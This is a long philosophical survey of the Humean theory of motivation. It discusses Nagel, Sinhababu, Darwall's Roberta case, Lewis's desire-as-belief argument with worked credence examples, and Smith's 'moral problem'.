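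Gibbons reads the Humean theory as a claim about which mental steps are reasonable, and he argues against it that moving from "I ought to do this" to doing it is reasonable. If he is right, that refutes Sinhababu, who accepts the generation claim. Smith's view could still be true, because he agrees that such beliefs can rationally lead to action and adds only that they do so through a desire.

Smith uses coherence to explain how a belief can have this effect. Suppose Anna believes that she would want to take tonight's dose if her desires were as coherent as possible. Her state of mind is then more coherent if she wants to take it than if she doesn't. Rational creatures have a capacity to make their states of mind more coherent, and Smith thinks this capacity explains the step from the belief to the desire. Anna does not need a further desire for coherence.

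Smith and Jeanette Kennett use the same idea to explain self-control. If Anna wants to skip the dose more than she wants to take it, and people always act on desire, it is puzzling how she could stop herself. Smith and Kennett reply that something other than an action can change her desires. It may occur to her how ill she was last week, or she may find herself picturing a relapse, and these thoughts strengthen her desire to take the tablet. On their account, she has the thoughts because it is rational for her to have them, not because she wants to change her mind and believes they would help her do so. The teleological argument does not count against this explanation, because it applies only to what people do in pursuit of a goal. A Humean who thinks that some earlier desire must have prompted Anna's thoughts needs a different argument.

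## Is the theory a real discovery or true by definition?

Smith's argument supports the necessity claim only if "desire" covers every state that disposes a person to pursue something. The theory is then open to the objection that it is true by definition, since we would not need to study anyone's mind to know that nobody acts without a desire.

### Nagel's motivated desires

The best-known version of this charge is Nagel's point, in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), that a desire may accompany every purposeful act without being what moved the person. Nagel distinguishes unmotivated desires, such as hunger, which simply come over us, from motivated desires, which we arrive at by deliberating. Philippa Foot, who took up his argument, gives the example of a man who goes shopping today because he will otherwise be hungry tomorrow. He wants to avoid that hunger, but perhaps we can say so only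 because the thought of going hungry sent him to the shop.

Nagel also asks where a motivated desire comes from. If the man wants to avoid tomorrow's hunger because he has thought about tomorrow, the same thought explains both his desire and his trip, and neither may depend on an earlier desire. Reasoning would then have given him a new desire, contrary to the generation claim. That desire may still help cause the trip. *Nagel's Internalism* argues that a motivated desire can be among the causes of an action only if it is a real mental event and follows either a judgement with the power to motivate or some unmotivated desire. Nagel thinks that the judgement that one has a reason to act always has this power, so his account doesn't need the unmotivated desire.

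In *A Niggle at Nagel*, Pigden follows the argument from Nagel through Foot and John McDowell to Jonathan Dancy, who applied it to all desires, and he thinks it fails. If John is a son, it follows by definition that he has or has had parents, but not that they did nothing to bring him into existence. Likewise, even if "he went shopping to avoid hunger" entails "he wanted to avoid hunger", his desire may have helped cause him to go. The entailment may hold because nobody counts as acting on such a belief unless a desire is at work too.

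Pigden also doubts that the entailment holds. He thinks a desire underlies a set of dispositions. Someone who wants to whistle while he works is disposed to whistle, but also to get rid of chewing gum or a gag that stops him. A person could conceivably do one thing because she thought it would lead to a certain result, yet have no tendency to do anything else she thought would lead to it. Pigden says this would be psychologically weird, but he sees no contradiction in it. If he is right, it is not true by definition that whoever acts for the sake of a result wants it.

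For both philosophers, though for different reasons, the meanings of the words do not show that a desire helped to cause the shopping trip. When Pigden gave an earlier version of his paper at Reading, his audience suggested that Nagel had meant to establish only this. Pigden replies that Nagel needs more, because Nagel wants to show that callous people are making some kind of mistake. For that, a belief about someone's pain must be able to move human beings as they are by itself, not just conceivably move a person. Whether it can is a question about human psychology, which neither side can answer with a definition.

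### The wide and narrow senses of "desire"

G. F. Schueler developed the charge in *Desire* (1995). He separates desires proper, such as urges, cravings and wishes, from "pro attitudes", which cover whatever moves someone to act on purpose. Suppose Dora, a school governor, attends a dull meeting because she thinks it her duty. She wanted to go in the wide sense, since something in her mind moved her to go, but she had no desire to go in the narrow sense, and she would say so.

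In the wide sense of "desire", the Humean theory is empty. Nothing Dora did could count against it, because her going is all we need to credit her with a desire. In the narrow sense, the theory is a substantive claim, and Dora looks like a counterexample. Critics worry that Humeans switch between the two senses, defending the claim that everyone who acts has a desire in the wide sense and then concluding that a belief about duty could not move anyone who lacked a desire in the narrow one. That conclusion does not follow, because the wide sense allows that Dora's belief that she ought to go could itself be her pro attitude.

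Smith's dispositional account of desire gives the theory a little more content, but a belief about what they ought to do might dispose people in the same ways. To avoid Schueler's dilemma, a Humean needs to find a feature of desire, other than getting people to act, that beliefs lack.

### Sinhababu's theory

Neil Sinhababu has made the most developed attempt to do this, first in his 2009 article and then in his book *Humean Nature* (2017). His version of the theory has two principles:

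- The Desire-Belief Theory of Action: action requires a desire, and it requires no other state of mind except a belief about means.
- "Desire Out? Desire In!", his slightly stronger form of the generation claim: reasoning can change a desire only by starting from one.

Both principles go beyond the wide-sense truism. The first excludes any irreducible act of will or intention as a further requirement for action. It does not require a belief because, as Sinhababu explains in *A Treatise of Humean Nature* (2008), someone who simply wants to move his hand may not need the trivial belief that by moving his hand he would move it. Most objections are to the second principle. According to Sinhababu, Nagel, McDowell and Stephen Darwall accept the first and deny only the second. Thomas Scanlon also denies the first, because he thinks people often do what they have no desire to do, such as telling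 a friend some unwelcome news.

In the book, as summarised by Sinhababu (2018), in *Précis of Humean Nature*, the first principle is stronger still: a person is motivated to do something if and only if she has a desire for some end and believes that doing it would make that end more likely. He also lists effects of desire besides action:

- Pleasure and displeasure. Good news about something we want pleases us, roughly in proportion to the strength of the desire multiplied by the rise in its probability. Bad news displeases us in the same way, and so does vividly imagining that we won't get it.
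- Attention. We notice things that we associate with what we want. A hungry person notices the pie on the table and not the grain of the wood.
- Vividness. Seeing or picturing what we want strengthens all the effects of the desire.

The link between desire and pleasure gives a rough prediction. If a test result raises Anna's chance of recovery from 50 to 100 per cent, she should be about five times as pleased as if it had risen from 90 to 100, since her desire is equally strong in both cases but the increase is five times as large. In his dissertation, Sinhababu counts the power to motivate and the link with pleasure as essential to desire. He thinks desire's effects on attention, the effects of vivid images and the principle about reasoning are only contingent.

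Sinhababu would say that Dora went to the meeting because she had an aversion to neglecting her duty, and aversions are desires. That claim would be empty if her attendance were the only evidence for it. But he also predicts that she will be anxious if her car won't start, that her eyes will keep going to the clock, and that picturing her colleagues waiting for her will make the anxiety worse. Someone who attended out of duty and showed none of these effects, however vividly she imagined staying away, would be a counterexample.

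People who reliably do their duty often feel very little while doing it. Sinhababu explains that they don't expect to fail and so don't imagine failing. He would feel no fear in refusing a hundred dollars to jump out of a fourth-floor window, though he certainly wants to live. If a billionaire offered to give Doctors Without Borders a hundred million dollars if he jumped, he would have to consider it seriously, and the thought of the fall would become horrible. So his theory can explain an absence of feeling only when the prospect of failure isn't vivid, and we can test whether that explanation applies.

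One passage in the summary weakens the test. When a state that causes behaviour has no link with pleasure or displeasure, as in some purely compulsive behaviour, Sinhababu says that the behaviour is not intentional action. That may be true of compulsions, but if he said the same about a calm, dutiful person whom nothing could make anxious, he would be making the theory true by definition, which is Schueler's complaint. To keep the theory testable, he needs another way to tell whether she acted on purpose. He might ask, for example, whether she can explain why she went and would have found another route if the road had been closed.

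Nomy Arpaly, reviewing *Humean Nature* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, also thinks that the effects of desire occur without one another more often than Sinhababu allows. Some people greatly enjoy daydreaming about things they would never do, even for a good bribe and with a magic ring that made them invisible. Competing desires might explain why they hold back, but then how much someone enjoys a daydream is a poor guide to how she will act. Arpaly is a milder Humean, who allows that habits, some emotional reactions and some intentions can move people without a desire.

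She gives a counterexample to his account of intention, which matters because his first principle leaves no room for intentions as a separate source of action. On that account, someone intends a result if she wants it, believes that a situation will arise in which a certain act of hers could make it more likely, and would do the act at once if she thought the situation had arrived. Claudine wants to sleep with her former partner Gunnar, who is coming to Paris, and she would ask him out if he were there now. But she also wants to avoid getting entangled with him again, hopes that she will resist, and is even considering going to Australia until he leaves. She meets all three conditions, yet it would be strange to say that she intends to sleep with him. This is a good objection to the definition, but it does not show that an intention can move someone who has no desire.

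### Roberta and the boycott

Darwall's *Impartial Reason* (1983) contains the example that Humeans and their critics have argued over most directly. Roberta grows up comfortably in a small town, vaguely aware that there is poverty somewhere. At university she sees a film about textile workers in the southern United States, and it shocks and dismays her. The workers earn low wages and contract a lung disease from their work, and their employers undermine their attempts to unionize, sometimes violently. In the discussion afterwards, someone suggests promoting a boycott of one company's goods, and Roberta decides to spend a few hours a week handing out leaflets at local stores.

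According to Darwall, the film made Roberta vividly aware of the workers' suffering, she took their suffering as a reason to help, and so she came to want to help. His explanation doesn't include any earlier desire. According to Sinhababu, Roberta already wanted people not to suffer. The film showed her that the workers were suffering more than she had thought, the discussion showed her something that might reduce their suffering, and she came to want to hand out leaflets as a means of reducing it.

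One of Darwall's two arguments against the Humean story is that Roberta need not have had a general desire to relieve suffering and seen the film as an opportunity to satisfy it. Sinhababu agrees that this would be an odd description, but he attributes a different desire to her. On his account, she wanted people not to suffer, and would have been just as glad if someone else had rescued the workers. News of suffering is bad news to someone with that desire, so her dismay makes sense, whereas someone who wanted to relieve suffering herself would have welcomed the opportunity.

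The other argument is that desires make people think about their objects and look for ways to achieve them, which Roberta had not done about suffering before the film. Sinhababu replies that he strongly wants his mother not to come to harm, but most days he never thinks about it, because she is healthy and lives in a safe place. If he heard that she was in danger, or even woke from a bad dream about her, the desire would take over his thoughts. Likewise, nothing in Roberta's sheltered life had triggered her aversion to suffering.

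Arpaly finds this reply convincing and offers a non-moral parallel. Carrie is carefree about money until she reads a powerful account of what happens to people who don't save for retirement. She suddenly becomes anxious and starts to invest. Carrie probably already wanted to be comfortable in old age, since otherwise the account would not have worried her.

Roberta's shock is the best evidence in Darwall's story that she had an earlier desire, but it doesn't show when she acquired it. The first few scenes of the film might have given her an aversion to the workers' suffering, which then made the rest of the film distressing. Sinhababu also imagines Pinkerton, who understands the film as well as Roberta does but despises the workers, and afterwards looks for a job helping management intimidate them. Pinkerton's case shows that the facts alone don't determine how a viewer will respond. Darwall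 can accept this, because he thinks imagination and sensitivity are part of what enables people to respond to reasons. As with Clara and the mango, Roberta might differ from Pinkerton because she already had a desire or only because she was ready to acquire one.

We would need to know what Roberta was like before the film. If a classmate's injury or a sad novel used to upset her, and if she was pleased to hear that a distant famine had ended, that would favour Sinhababu. If equally vivid suffering had never moved her, and she began to mind only when she accepted that it gave her a reason to help, that would favour Darwall.

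Even then, Sinhababu could keep his second principle, which says only that *reasoning* cannot create a desire without starting from one. Food poisoning can end a taste for oysters without any reasoning, and perhaps the film worked on Roberta in a similar way. Darwall would therefore do better with an example in which nothing vivid has affected the person. Suppose she reads a dry argument that other people's pain matters as much as her own, accepts it, and begins to care about strangers. Later she finds a flaw in the argument and stops caring. If her concern came and went with the argument, as a belief would, it would be hard to deny that reasoning had produced it.

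Sinhababu might still say that this was some process other than reasoning. King (2018), in *The Mechanics and Psychology of Practical Reasoning*, questions Sinhababu's conditions on reasoning and asks whether a theory of reasoning can be neutral about how people ought to reason. The question matters for Sinhababu because if a change of mind counts as reasoning only when it starts from a desire, then "Desire Out? Desire In!" is true by definition, and the old complaint about the word "desire" also applies to the word "reasoning".

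Brain research has not yet settled the matter. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral psychology, empirical work in* (2012) reports that the brain's reward system, where some researchers locate our ultimate desires, seems essential for normal motivation. Actions that bypass it include habits and the tics of Tourette's syndrome, which are poor examples of moral action. But this shows at most that a desire comes before normal action, and Darwall agrees with that. The relevant evidence would be about whether the desire is always there before the belief that one ought to act.

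### Is the Humean explanation simpler?

Both explanations fit what Darwall tells us about Roberta, so Sinhababu appeals to simplicity. Everyone accepts that hunger, thirst and lust are desires, and that reasoning neither creates nor removes them. If desires of the same general kind can also explain Roberta's leaflets and Dora's attendance, we need not suppose that beliefs can motivate too.

He applies the same argument to the feeling of obligation. A teacher who has promised to return essays by morning, and is tempted by a party, feels excited about the party and anxious about breaking his promise. An anti-Humean may say that a desire causes the excitement and a belief about duty causes the anxiety. But a man sitting among bees also feels anxious and moves away, without any thought of duty, so both sides must accept that aversions exist and cause anxiety. The anti-Humean can't attribute the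 man's anxiety to prudence, since prudence sometimes feels quite different, as when an investor is excited about land he expects to rise in value. Once we accept aversions, we can explain the teacher's anxiety without the motivating belief. An anti-Humean who says that the belief has its own effects on pleasure, attention and vividness has given it the properties of desire.

This is a good argument against a special feeling of obligation unlike anything else in the mind, but it is weaker in Roberta's case. Sinhababu says that the process Darwall needs does not occur in any uncontroversial case. But people constantly change their beliefs when they recognise a reason to, and Darwall can say that desires sometimes respond to reasons in the same way. The Humean explanation also has to posit an unnoticed earlier desire whenever someone seems to acquire a new concern. Simplicity is a fair way to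 choose between explanations that fit the same facts, but facts about Roberta's earlier life could distinguish these two.

Noggle (1997), in *The Nature of Motivation*, had already turned the appeal to economy against the Humean by asking why we need two types of mental state to explain action if one will do. His cognitivist replaces every desire that something happen with a belief that it ought to happen, where "ought" means only that there is some reason to bring it about. Hunger becomes a standing belief that one ought to eat when one's blood sugar falls, together with an internal gauge of blood sugar. A goal can be part of such a belief, just as a computer can pursue a goal whether it is programmed with "let it be so" or "the goal is now this". Noggle concludes that the two theories differ only in notation. Two psychologists watching the same person, one recording desires and the other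 beliefs about what ought to happen, would agree about what she was aiming at and what she would do next.

Sinhababu's list of effects does not by itself decide between the Humean and cognitivist views, because the cognitivist can attribute the same effects to beliefs about what ought to happen. Ordinary beliefs, such as the belief that the cat is on the mat, don't have these effects, so the cognitivist ends up with two very different kinds of belief where the Humean has beliefs and desires. Noggle grants that the usual vocabulary is slightly clearer, since hunger comes from bodily drives and ordinary beliefs come from the senses, but he calls this "a very hollow victory".

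But the disagreement about Roberta is more than notational. Noggle's cognitivist thinks that some motivating beliefs are basic, and that people derive new motivating beliefs from those they already have, using ordinary beliefs about means. This is very close to Sinhababu's picture, with basic beliefs in place of intrinsic desires. Noggle leaves it to psychology to find out which beliefs are basic. Darwall can ask in either vocabulary whether Roberta could have reasoned her way to a new basic motive when she learned how the workers lived.

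## Does decision theory show that desires are not beliefs about what is good?

Noggle holds that the choice between desires and beliefs about what ought to happen is only a matter of notation. The American philosopher David Lewis thought he could prove that the difference is real. Degrees of belief change with evidence according to the rules of probability. Degrees of desire follow a different rule, and Lewis argued that they cannot continue to match degrees of belief about what is good as the evidence changes.

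*Desire as belief* (Lewis 1999; first published in *Mind* in 1988) starts from a hiring decision. A university department must choose between Neiss, your affable and fair-minded old friend, and Meane, who is quite the opposite but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that hiring Meane would be good, all things considered. An anti-Humean concludes that a belief has moved you against your desires. Lewis replies that some desires are cold. You want to hire the best candidate as well as to have Neiss as a colleague, but you feel enthusiasm only at the thought of having Neiss.

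Lewis counts any state that moves people as a desire, so an anti-Humean can accept his reply and add that the cold desire is itself the belief that hiring Meane would be good. Lewis tested this suggestion with decision theory, the mathematical theory of rational choice.

### Credence and value

In decision theory, a person's credence in A, written C(A), is how confident she is that A is true, on a scale from 0 to 1. Her conditional credence C(G | A) is how confident she is of G supposing that A is true. It equals C(A and G) divided by C(A). If she learns A and nothing else, her credence in G should become C(G | A). This rule is called conditionalization.

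The other number, V(A), measures how desirable she finds A. *Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit 2004) explains that if A could come true in several ways, V(A) is the average of the values of those ways, weighted by how likely each is given A. Suppose Helen belongs to the department but missed the vote. She values Meane's getting the job at 1 if it is good and 0 if it isn't. Supposing that Meane got the job, she is 40 per cent confident that this is good. So she values Meane's getting it at 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0, or 0.4.

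Lewis argues against the equation V(A) = C(G), where V(A) is how much a rational person desires A and C(G) is her credence in G, the statement that A is good. He lets anti-Humeans mean what they like by "good", but requires the equation to hold for every A and in every rational state of mind. He ignores degrees of goodness for simplicity, although Williams (2010) notes in *Counterfactual desire as belief* that Lewis extended the proof to cover them. If the equation were true, Helen's beliefs would fix her desires, contrary to the separability claim.

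### The derivation

The 1988 proof used a more general rule for changing credences and some difficult algebra. Lewis later called it "needlessly complicated". In *Desire as belief II* (Lewis 1999), which first appeared in 1996, he took Hume to mean that belief is the slave of desire, and gave a shorter proof. With A as "Meane got the job", it runs:

1. Before Helen hears any news, V(A) = C(G).
2. If she learns A, her credence in G becomes C(G | A). The equation must still hold, so the value she now gives to A is C(G | A).
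3. Learning A does not change the value she gives to A.
4. So C(G | A) = C(G).

V(A) measures how good things are if A is true. Step 3 sounds wrong if we instead think of a desire as a craving that ends once we have what we want. The weights in V(A) already assume A, so learning that A is true doesn't change them. Step 3 also requires the values of the individual outcomes to stay fixed. Lewis argued that they do, because a fully specific outcome settles everything, including what is good. *Desire-as-belief revisited* (Bradley and List 2009) quotes him as saying that in valuing such an outcome we "just follow the built-in hypothesis".

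Step 4 says that A and G are independent, which means that learning one does not affect Helen's confidence in the other. This is a strange thing to require of her, because if she trusts her colleagues' judgement, the news that they chose Meane should make her more confident that choosing Meane was good. But Lewis's proof doesn't rely on this. He shows that even if A and G start out independent, they need not remain so.

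### A remark in the corridor

Suppose that Helen has a credence of 0.5 that Meane got the job (A) and 0.4 that it would be good for Meane to get it (G), and that these are independent. A colleague who knows the result won't reveal it, but says, "If Meane didn't get it, that's a pity, because it would have been good." Helen trusts him completely, so she learns "A or G". This rules out the possibility that Meane didn't get the job and it wouldn't have been good. Conditionalization divides her credences in the other three possibilities by 0.7, so that they again add up to 1.

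| Possibility | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| Meane got the job, and that is good | 0.2 | 0.29 |
| Meane got the job, and that is not good | 0.3 | 0.43 |
| Meane didn't get it, and it would have been good | 0.2 | 0.29 |
| Meane didn't get it, and it would not have been good | 0.3 | 0 |

Helen's credence that it is good for Meane to get the job has risen from 0.4 to 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. Her credence that it is good *given that Meane got it* is still 0.4, because the remark ruled out only a possibility in which Meane didn't get it. A and G are no longer independent, so the equation fails.

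We can also see the clash without steps 1 to 4. V(A) depends only on how likely the good and bad outcomes are if Meane got the job. Helen learned nothing about those likelihoods from the remark, so V(A) is still 0.4 and she is no more pleased by the prospect that Meane got the job. But her credence in G, that Meane's getting the job would be good, has risen to 0.57.

The proof needs Helen to give some credence to each of the four possibilities, but an anti-Humean who denied that anyone could do so would already have conceded. Loosening the equation does not help much either. Hájek and Pettit point out that its two sides can differ greatly in either direction, so a thesis of near-equality or proportionality fails too. If Helen had instead learned that A and G were not both true, as in Bradley and List's version, her credence in G would have fallen only to 0.25, but her credence in G given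 A would have fallen to 0.

### Price's repair

Huw Price proposed in 1989 that the anti-Humean should use the conditional credence, so that V(A) = C(G | A). This equation fits Helen's case both before and after the remark. In 1996 Lewis split the thesis he had originally attacked into two equations, Price's and the independence condition, and blamed the contradiction on the independence condition.

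Lewis replied that Price's equation amounts to a different theory. Every fully specific outcome is either good or not, so its value is 1 or 0. Let H be the statement that something good happens, meaning that one of the outcomes worth 1 comes about. Since V(A) is an average of ones and zeros, it equals the probability of getting a one, given A. So V(A) = C(H | A). The equation no longer involves separate statements about the goodness of particular things, only a single thing, H, that every rational person wants.

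Lewis named this view Desire by Necessity. It is anti-Humean because it makes one desire compulsory, but otherwise it looks like ordinary Humean psychology, in which Helen wants Meane to get the job only so far as she thinks something good will have happened if Meane does. Lewis called it "a form of anti-Humeanism, sure enough, but not the right form". He did not try to refute it, but others have tried. *A triviality result for the “Desire by Necessity” thesis* proves that the view and three other reasonable conditions can hold together only in trivial cases.

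Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, had already recommended this view to both Humeans and anti-Humeans, calling it "desire as expectation". On his version, people should desire things to the extent of their *expected* goodness, and neither side has to accept the thesis Lewis argues against. Williams agrees that the view is consistent but thinks anti-Humeans will want more, because it ties desire to judgements about complete outcomes, whereas we would expect someone to be moved also by the belief that giving this money to charity is good.

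Campbell (2017) argues in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'* that Lewis did not refute the original equation, V(A) = C(G). From it he derives C(G) = C(H | A), so a credence that A is good is already conditional on A. Learning A therefore cannot change that credence, and A and G are always independent. On this view, Lewis begged the question when he treated A and G as two overlapping possibilities.

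But the figures in Helen's table follow from probability theory alone, provided that "it is good for Meane to get the job" is a statement she can be right or wrong about. Her credence in any such statement must rise when she learns "A or G". If the thesis Lewis attacks implies that it doesn't rise, that is a reason to reject the thesis. Campbell expects Lewis to reply this way, using his earlier proof that no statement can always have a credence equal to a given conditional credence. Campbell answers that this would be a new argument, and that the earlier proof is controversial.

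Campbell also thinks that H could differ from one person to another, so that rational people need not share a basic desire. This weakens the view more than he acknowledges. If H can be anything, the equation V(A) = C(H | A) describes anyone with a single basic desire, and a Humean can accept that.

The original equation can still hold for a particular person at a particular time. In *The deontic logic of Desire as Belief*, Schwarz imagines Frederic, whose only basic desire is for H, which is now the proposition that things are as they ought to be. Frederic's desire for A equals his credence that A ought to be so, so that credence must equal C(H | A). Suppose A is one specific way for H to be true. Given A, H is certain, so Frederic must be certain that A ought to be so. But H could also be true without A, so he must give some credence to the claim that A ought *not* to be so. He therefore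 has to believe that there may be moral dilemmas, which is a strange consequence of merely wanting what ought to be.

### What would happen and what did happen

Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, give the anti-Humean three possible replies. The first is to replace V with the measure that causal decision theorists use. V weights each outcome by how likely it is given that A is true, while the causal measure weights it by how likely it would be if someone brought A about. Williams illustrates the difference with two sentences. If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else did. But if Oswald *hadn't* shot Kennedy, Kennedy would probably have survived. If desire matches the causal measure, learning A can change the value of A, and step 3 fails.

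Lewis accepted causal decision theory, but only as a theory of choice. He thought V was the right measure of how desirable a state of affairs is, as opposed to how wise it would be to bring it about. Winning a million dollars is highly desirable even for someone who can do nothing to win it. Byrne and Hájek object to separating the two. Williams also finds it odd to say that it could be rational for someone to prevent A when she wants A all things considered and A is entirely in her power.

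He nevertheless argues that changing the measure doesn't save the equation. For a person who is certain about which causes have which effects, the two sets of weights are the same, so Lewis's proof still applies to her. One such person is enough to refute the equation, because it has to hold in every rational state of mind. Williams finds one version of causal decision theory that blocks the proof, but rejects that version for other reasons.

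Byrne and Hájek's second suggestion is that the refutation applies only to extremely idealised agents. Real people don't have an exact credence in every statement. But Helen's case doesn't depend on exact credences, since anyone who heard the remark in the corridor could become more confident of G without finding A more attractive. The third suggestion, that decision theory cannot express what anti-Humeans mean, is harder to assess without a rival account of desire's strength.

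### Does "good" keep its meaning?

Lewis assumes that "A is good" expresses the same statement, G, for everyone, whatever their state of mind. Hájek and Pettit drop this assumption. G. E. Moore described a theory on which "A is good" means "I approve of A", so that people in different states of mind express different statements with the same words. If "good" works like this, the corridor remark that changes Helen's credences may also change which statement counts as G. Her credence in the old G is 0.57, but her credence in the new one could be 0.4, as the equation requires.

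Lewis foresaw the move and called it "too easy". For almost any pair of credences and values, we can find some statement whose credence equals V(A), but nothing makes that statement mean that A is good. Hájek and Pettit answer that established ethical theories give real content to a statement that shifts with the agent's credences. On one such theory, the right act is the one with the best expected results by the agent's own credences, so what she is saying when she calls an act right depends on those credences.

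This view makes it hard to describe a change of mind. Helen would like to say that the remark made her more confident of the thing she had doubted. But if the meaning of "good" has changed, the remark raised her credence in something she no longer calls good. Disagreement is also hard to describe, because if I report my approval and you report your disapproval, neither of us has denied what the other said. Hájek and Pettit reply that people who assume they have similar minds can treat a difference in attitude as a sign that one of them has made a mistake.

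They also concede that their reply may be compatible with the spirit of Hume's view. Hume presumably meant to separate desires from beliefs about a world that does not depend on our desires, whereas the beliefs their reply relies on are partly about the believer's own attitudes.

### What can Helen learn?

Williams thinks the weakest point in the proof is its assumption that a rational person could learn any statement. Perhaps nobody can take in pure information about "A or G" without changing any of her other opinions about what is good.

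Bradley and List develop a related idea by separating facts from values. They treat each possibility as a pair of a complete set of non-evaluative facts and a complete set of evaluative ones, and assume that the person's credences about the two are independent. If A is non-evaluative and G is purely evaluative, the equation then still holds after the person learns more non-evaluative facts. Learning "A or G" doesn't count as a test, because it mixes the two kinds of fact.

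This shows that the equation is consistent in a very limited range of cases. On this model, no plain fact can change a purely evaluative belief. Yet Helen's opinion about Meane surely ought to respond to facts about Meane's teaching, or to the opinion of a colleague with good judgement. Bradley and List do not claim that facts and values are always separate in this way. They think the least objectionable version of the thesis covers only descriptions that settle all the plain facts, and once those are settled, Helen has little left to learn about Meane.

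They also argue that where facts and values are correlated, we should doubt step 3 instead. In their example, athletes who are good at the high jump and poor at sprinting will prefer that athletic merit depend mostly on jumping. If they learn that they will sprint well, they may prefer that it depend mostly on sprinting, so the values of outcomes are not fixed. But this works because the athletes already had a desire to come out well by whatever standard is correct. An anti-Humean who denies step 3 in Helen's case has to explain why learning that Meane got the job should change how desirable she finds it, when each outcome already includes whether it is good or bad.

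### Which anti-Humeans should worry

Lewis defended Humeanism only "against one sort of opponent". That opponent holds that for each thing we might want, there is a fixed statement that it is good, which is true or false independently of our attitudes. The opponent also holds that the strength of every rational person's desire for the thing matches her credence in that statement. Assuming that V measures desire and that conditionalization is a permissible way to learn from any evidence, Lewis's argument refutes the opponent's view, as well as the looser view that greater confidence that something is good must always bring a stronger desire for it.

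Little's position survives because she ties motivation to beliefs that belong to a full understanding of how to live. The equation broke down for Helen because she was unsure whether hiring Meane would be good. Someone already certain that it would be good cannot become more confident when she hears the corridor remark, and her credence that it would be good, given that Meane got the job, is also 1. Darwall's account of Roberta survives for a different reason. He claims that recognising the workers' suffering as a reason to help produced her desire, while the equation concerns only the strengths of a belief and a desire held at the same time. Philosophers who think that a belief can move us with no desire at all can deny that V represents everything that motivates.

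Noggle must choose whether his cognitivist's beliefs about what ought to happen obey the rules of probability. If they do, the corridor remark will strengthen Helen's belief that Meane ought to get the job without making that prospect more attractive to her, and the two notations will describe her differently. If instead the strength of such a belief is an average over the ways the thing could come about, it will match her desire exactly, but it will not respond to new evidence as her other beliefs do.

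## Can moral judgements be beliefs and still motivate?

Lewis's opponent thought that the strength of a rational person's desire for a thing matches her confidence that it is good. Many philosophers who find this too strong still think moral judgements bring some motivation. Suppose Nina judges that it is right to give part of her salary to famine relief. If she had no motivation to give, we might doubt that she meant it. But if her judgement is a belief, and no belief guarantees a desire, it is hard to see where her motivation comes from.

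Michael Smith called this "the moral problem". He set it out in his part of the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value*, by Smith, Lewis and Johnston, and later gave a book the same name. The problem arises from three claims:

- Moral cognitivism: to judge that an act is right is to believe that it is right.
- Motivational internalism: necessarily, anyone who judges that it is right for her to do something has some motivation to do it.
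- The Humean theory of motivation: no one is motivated to act without a desire (the necessity claim), and no belief guarantees any desire (the separability claim).

Each claim is plausible, but together they lead to a contradiction:

1. Nina judges that it is right to give. By cognitivism, her judgement is a belief.
2. By internalism, she could not have this judgement without some motivation to give.
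3. By the necessity claim, she could not have this motivation without wanting to give, either for its own sake or as a means to something else.
4. So she could not have this belief without wanting to give.
5. By the separability claim, she could.

The generation claim plays no part here, so Smith, who rejects it, still faces the problem.

### "Other things being equal"

Internalism is too strong as it stands. In his symposium paper, Smith quotes Michael Stocker's description of people who still see a good clearly but have lost the will to pursue it through illness, tiredness or despair. Star adds in *Smith, Michael*, an entry in a reference work on Australasian philosophy, that strict internalism would rule out weakness of will that removes all of someone's motivation to do what she judges right. Smith therefore claims only that someone who judges it right to do something is either motivated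 to do it or practically irrational.

With this weaker internalism, the derivation fails at step 2. We can conclude only that Nina must want to give if she has her belief and is rational. Since she might be irrational, she could have the belief without the desire, as the separability claim requires. David Brink made this objection in 1997, arguing that only a strong internalism conflicts with the other two claims.

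Smith rejected the objection, but his earlier symposium paper suggests one reason why a puzzle remains. There he described the problem as "some sort of necessary connection" between a belief and a desire, and the weaker internalism still posits one. Most beliefs have no such connection. Ben knows that the tablets in his drawer would cure him, and a Humean would not call him irrational merely for being indifferent to that. So we need to know what is special about a belief that something is right. Anyone who agrees with Hume that reason can criticise a desire only when it depends on a false belief has no answer, and for them the conflict returns.

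Brink therefore seems right that cognitivism, the weaker internalism, the necessity claim and the separability claim can all be true together. The remaining task is to explain how a mere belief could make it irrational not to want something.

### Morals and reason in the Treatise

The problem descends from an argument in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, the section that opens the third book of Hume's *Treatise* (3.1.1). Hume was attacking philosophers who held that right and wrong are eternal relations, the same for every rational being that considers them. He argued as follows:

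1. Morals "excite passions, and produce or prevent actions".
2. Reason alone can never do this.
3. So the rules of morality "are not conclusions of our reason".

Hume's first step is that morality influences action. He argues that nobody would take such pains to teach it if it had no influence on us, and that we know from experience that people are often "govern'd by their duties". The second step, that reason alone cannot motivate action, is the thesis he had defended in the previous book.

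Pigden objects that this evidence proves too little. Nobody would print warnings on cigarette packets if they had no effect on smokers, yet the belief that smoking kills motivates only people who want to live. Moral beliefs may similarly depend on a desire to do right, which parents take care to instil. Hume needs moral judgements to move us without the help of a desire we already have, and he gives no argument for that.

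Modern writers who use Hume's argument usually conclude that moral judgements are not beliefs at all. Scholars dispute whether Hume thought so. He wrote that duty *often* governs people, which is much weaker than internalism. His conclusion also concerns reason, and if reason is only one way of forming beliefs, moral judgements could be beliefs formed in another way. Pigden also points to Hume's comparison of vice and virtue with "sounds, colours, heat and cold". Hume took these to be perceptions in the mind, yet nobody supposes he thought "this rose is red" could not be true. According to Pigden, readers for two centuries took Hume to be a follower of Francis Hutcheson. For Hutcheson, calling an act virtuous meant, very roughly, saying that it tends to win the approval of a suitable observer, which one can believe truly or falsely.

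Hume traces moral distinctions to feelings of approval and disapproval, and he says that passions cannot be true or false. If a moral judgement is itself a feeling of approval, then it is not a belief, as the modern view holds. But Hume may instead mean that it is a belief about what would win approval, and he is not clear which. *Expressivism, motivation internalism, and Hume* therefore doubts that he held the modern view "in any straightforward manner".

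### Judgements as attitudes

Non-cognitivists give up the first of the three claims. A. J. Ayer, R. M. Hare and Simon Blackburn defended versions of the view that someone who calls an act right is expressing an attitude or prescribing conduct rather than stating a belief. If Nina's judgement is a kind of approval that includes wanting to give, there is no gap to explain between her judgement and her motivation.

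The view also fits how people's motives change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Jones, who protests outside an abortion clinic. Thomson then convinces her that abortion is permissible, and we would expect her to stop protesting. If her old judgement was an attitude, she lost her motive for protesting when she gave it up.

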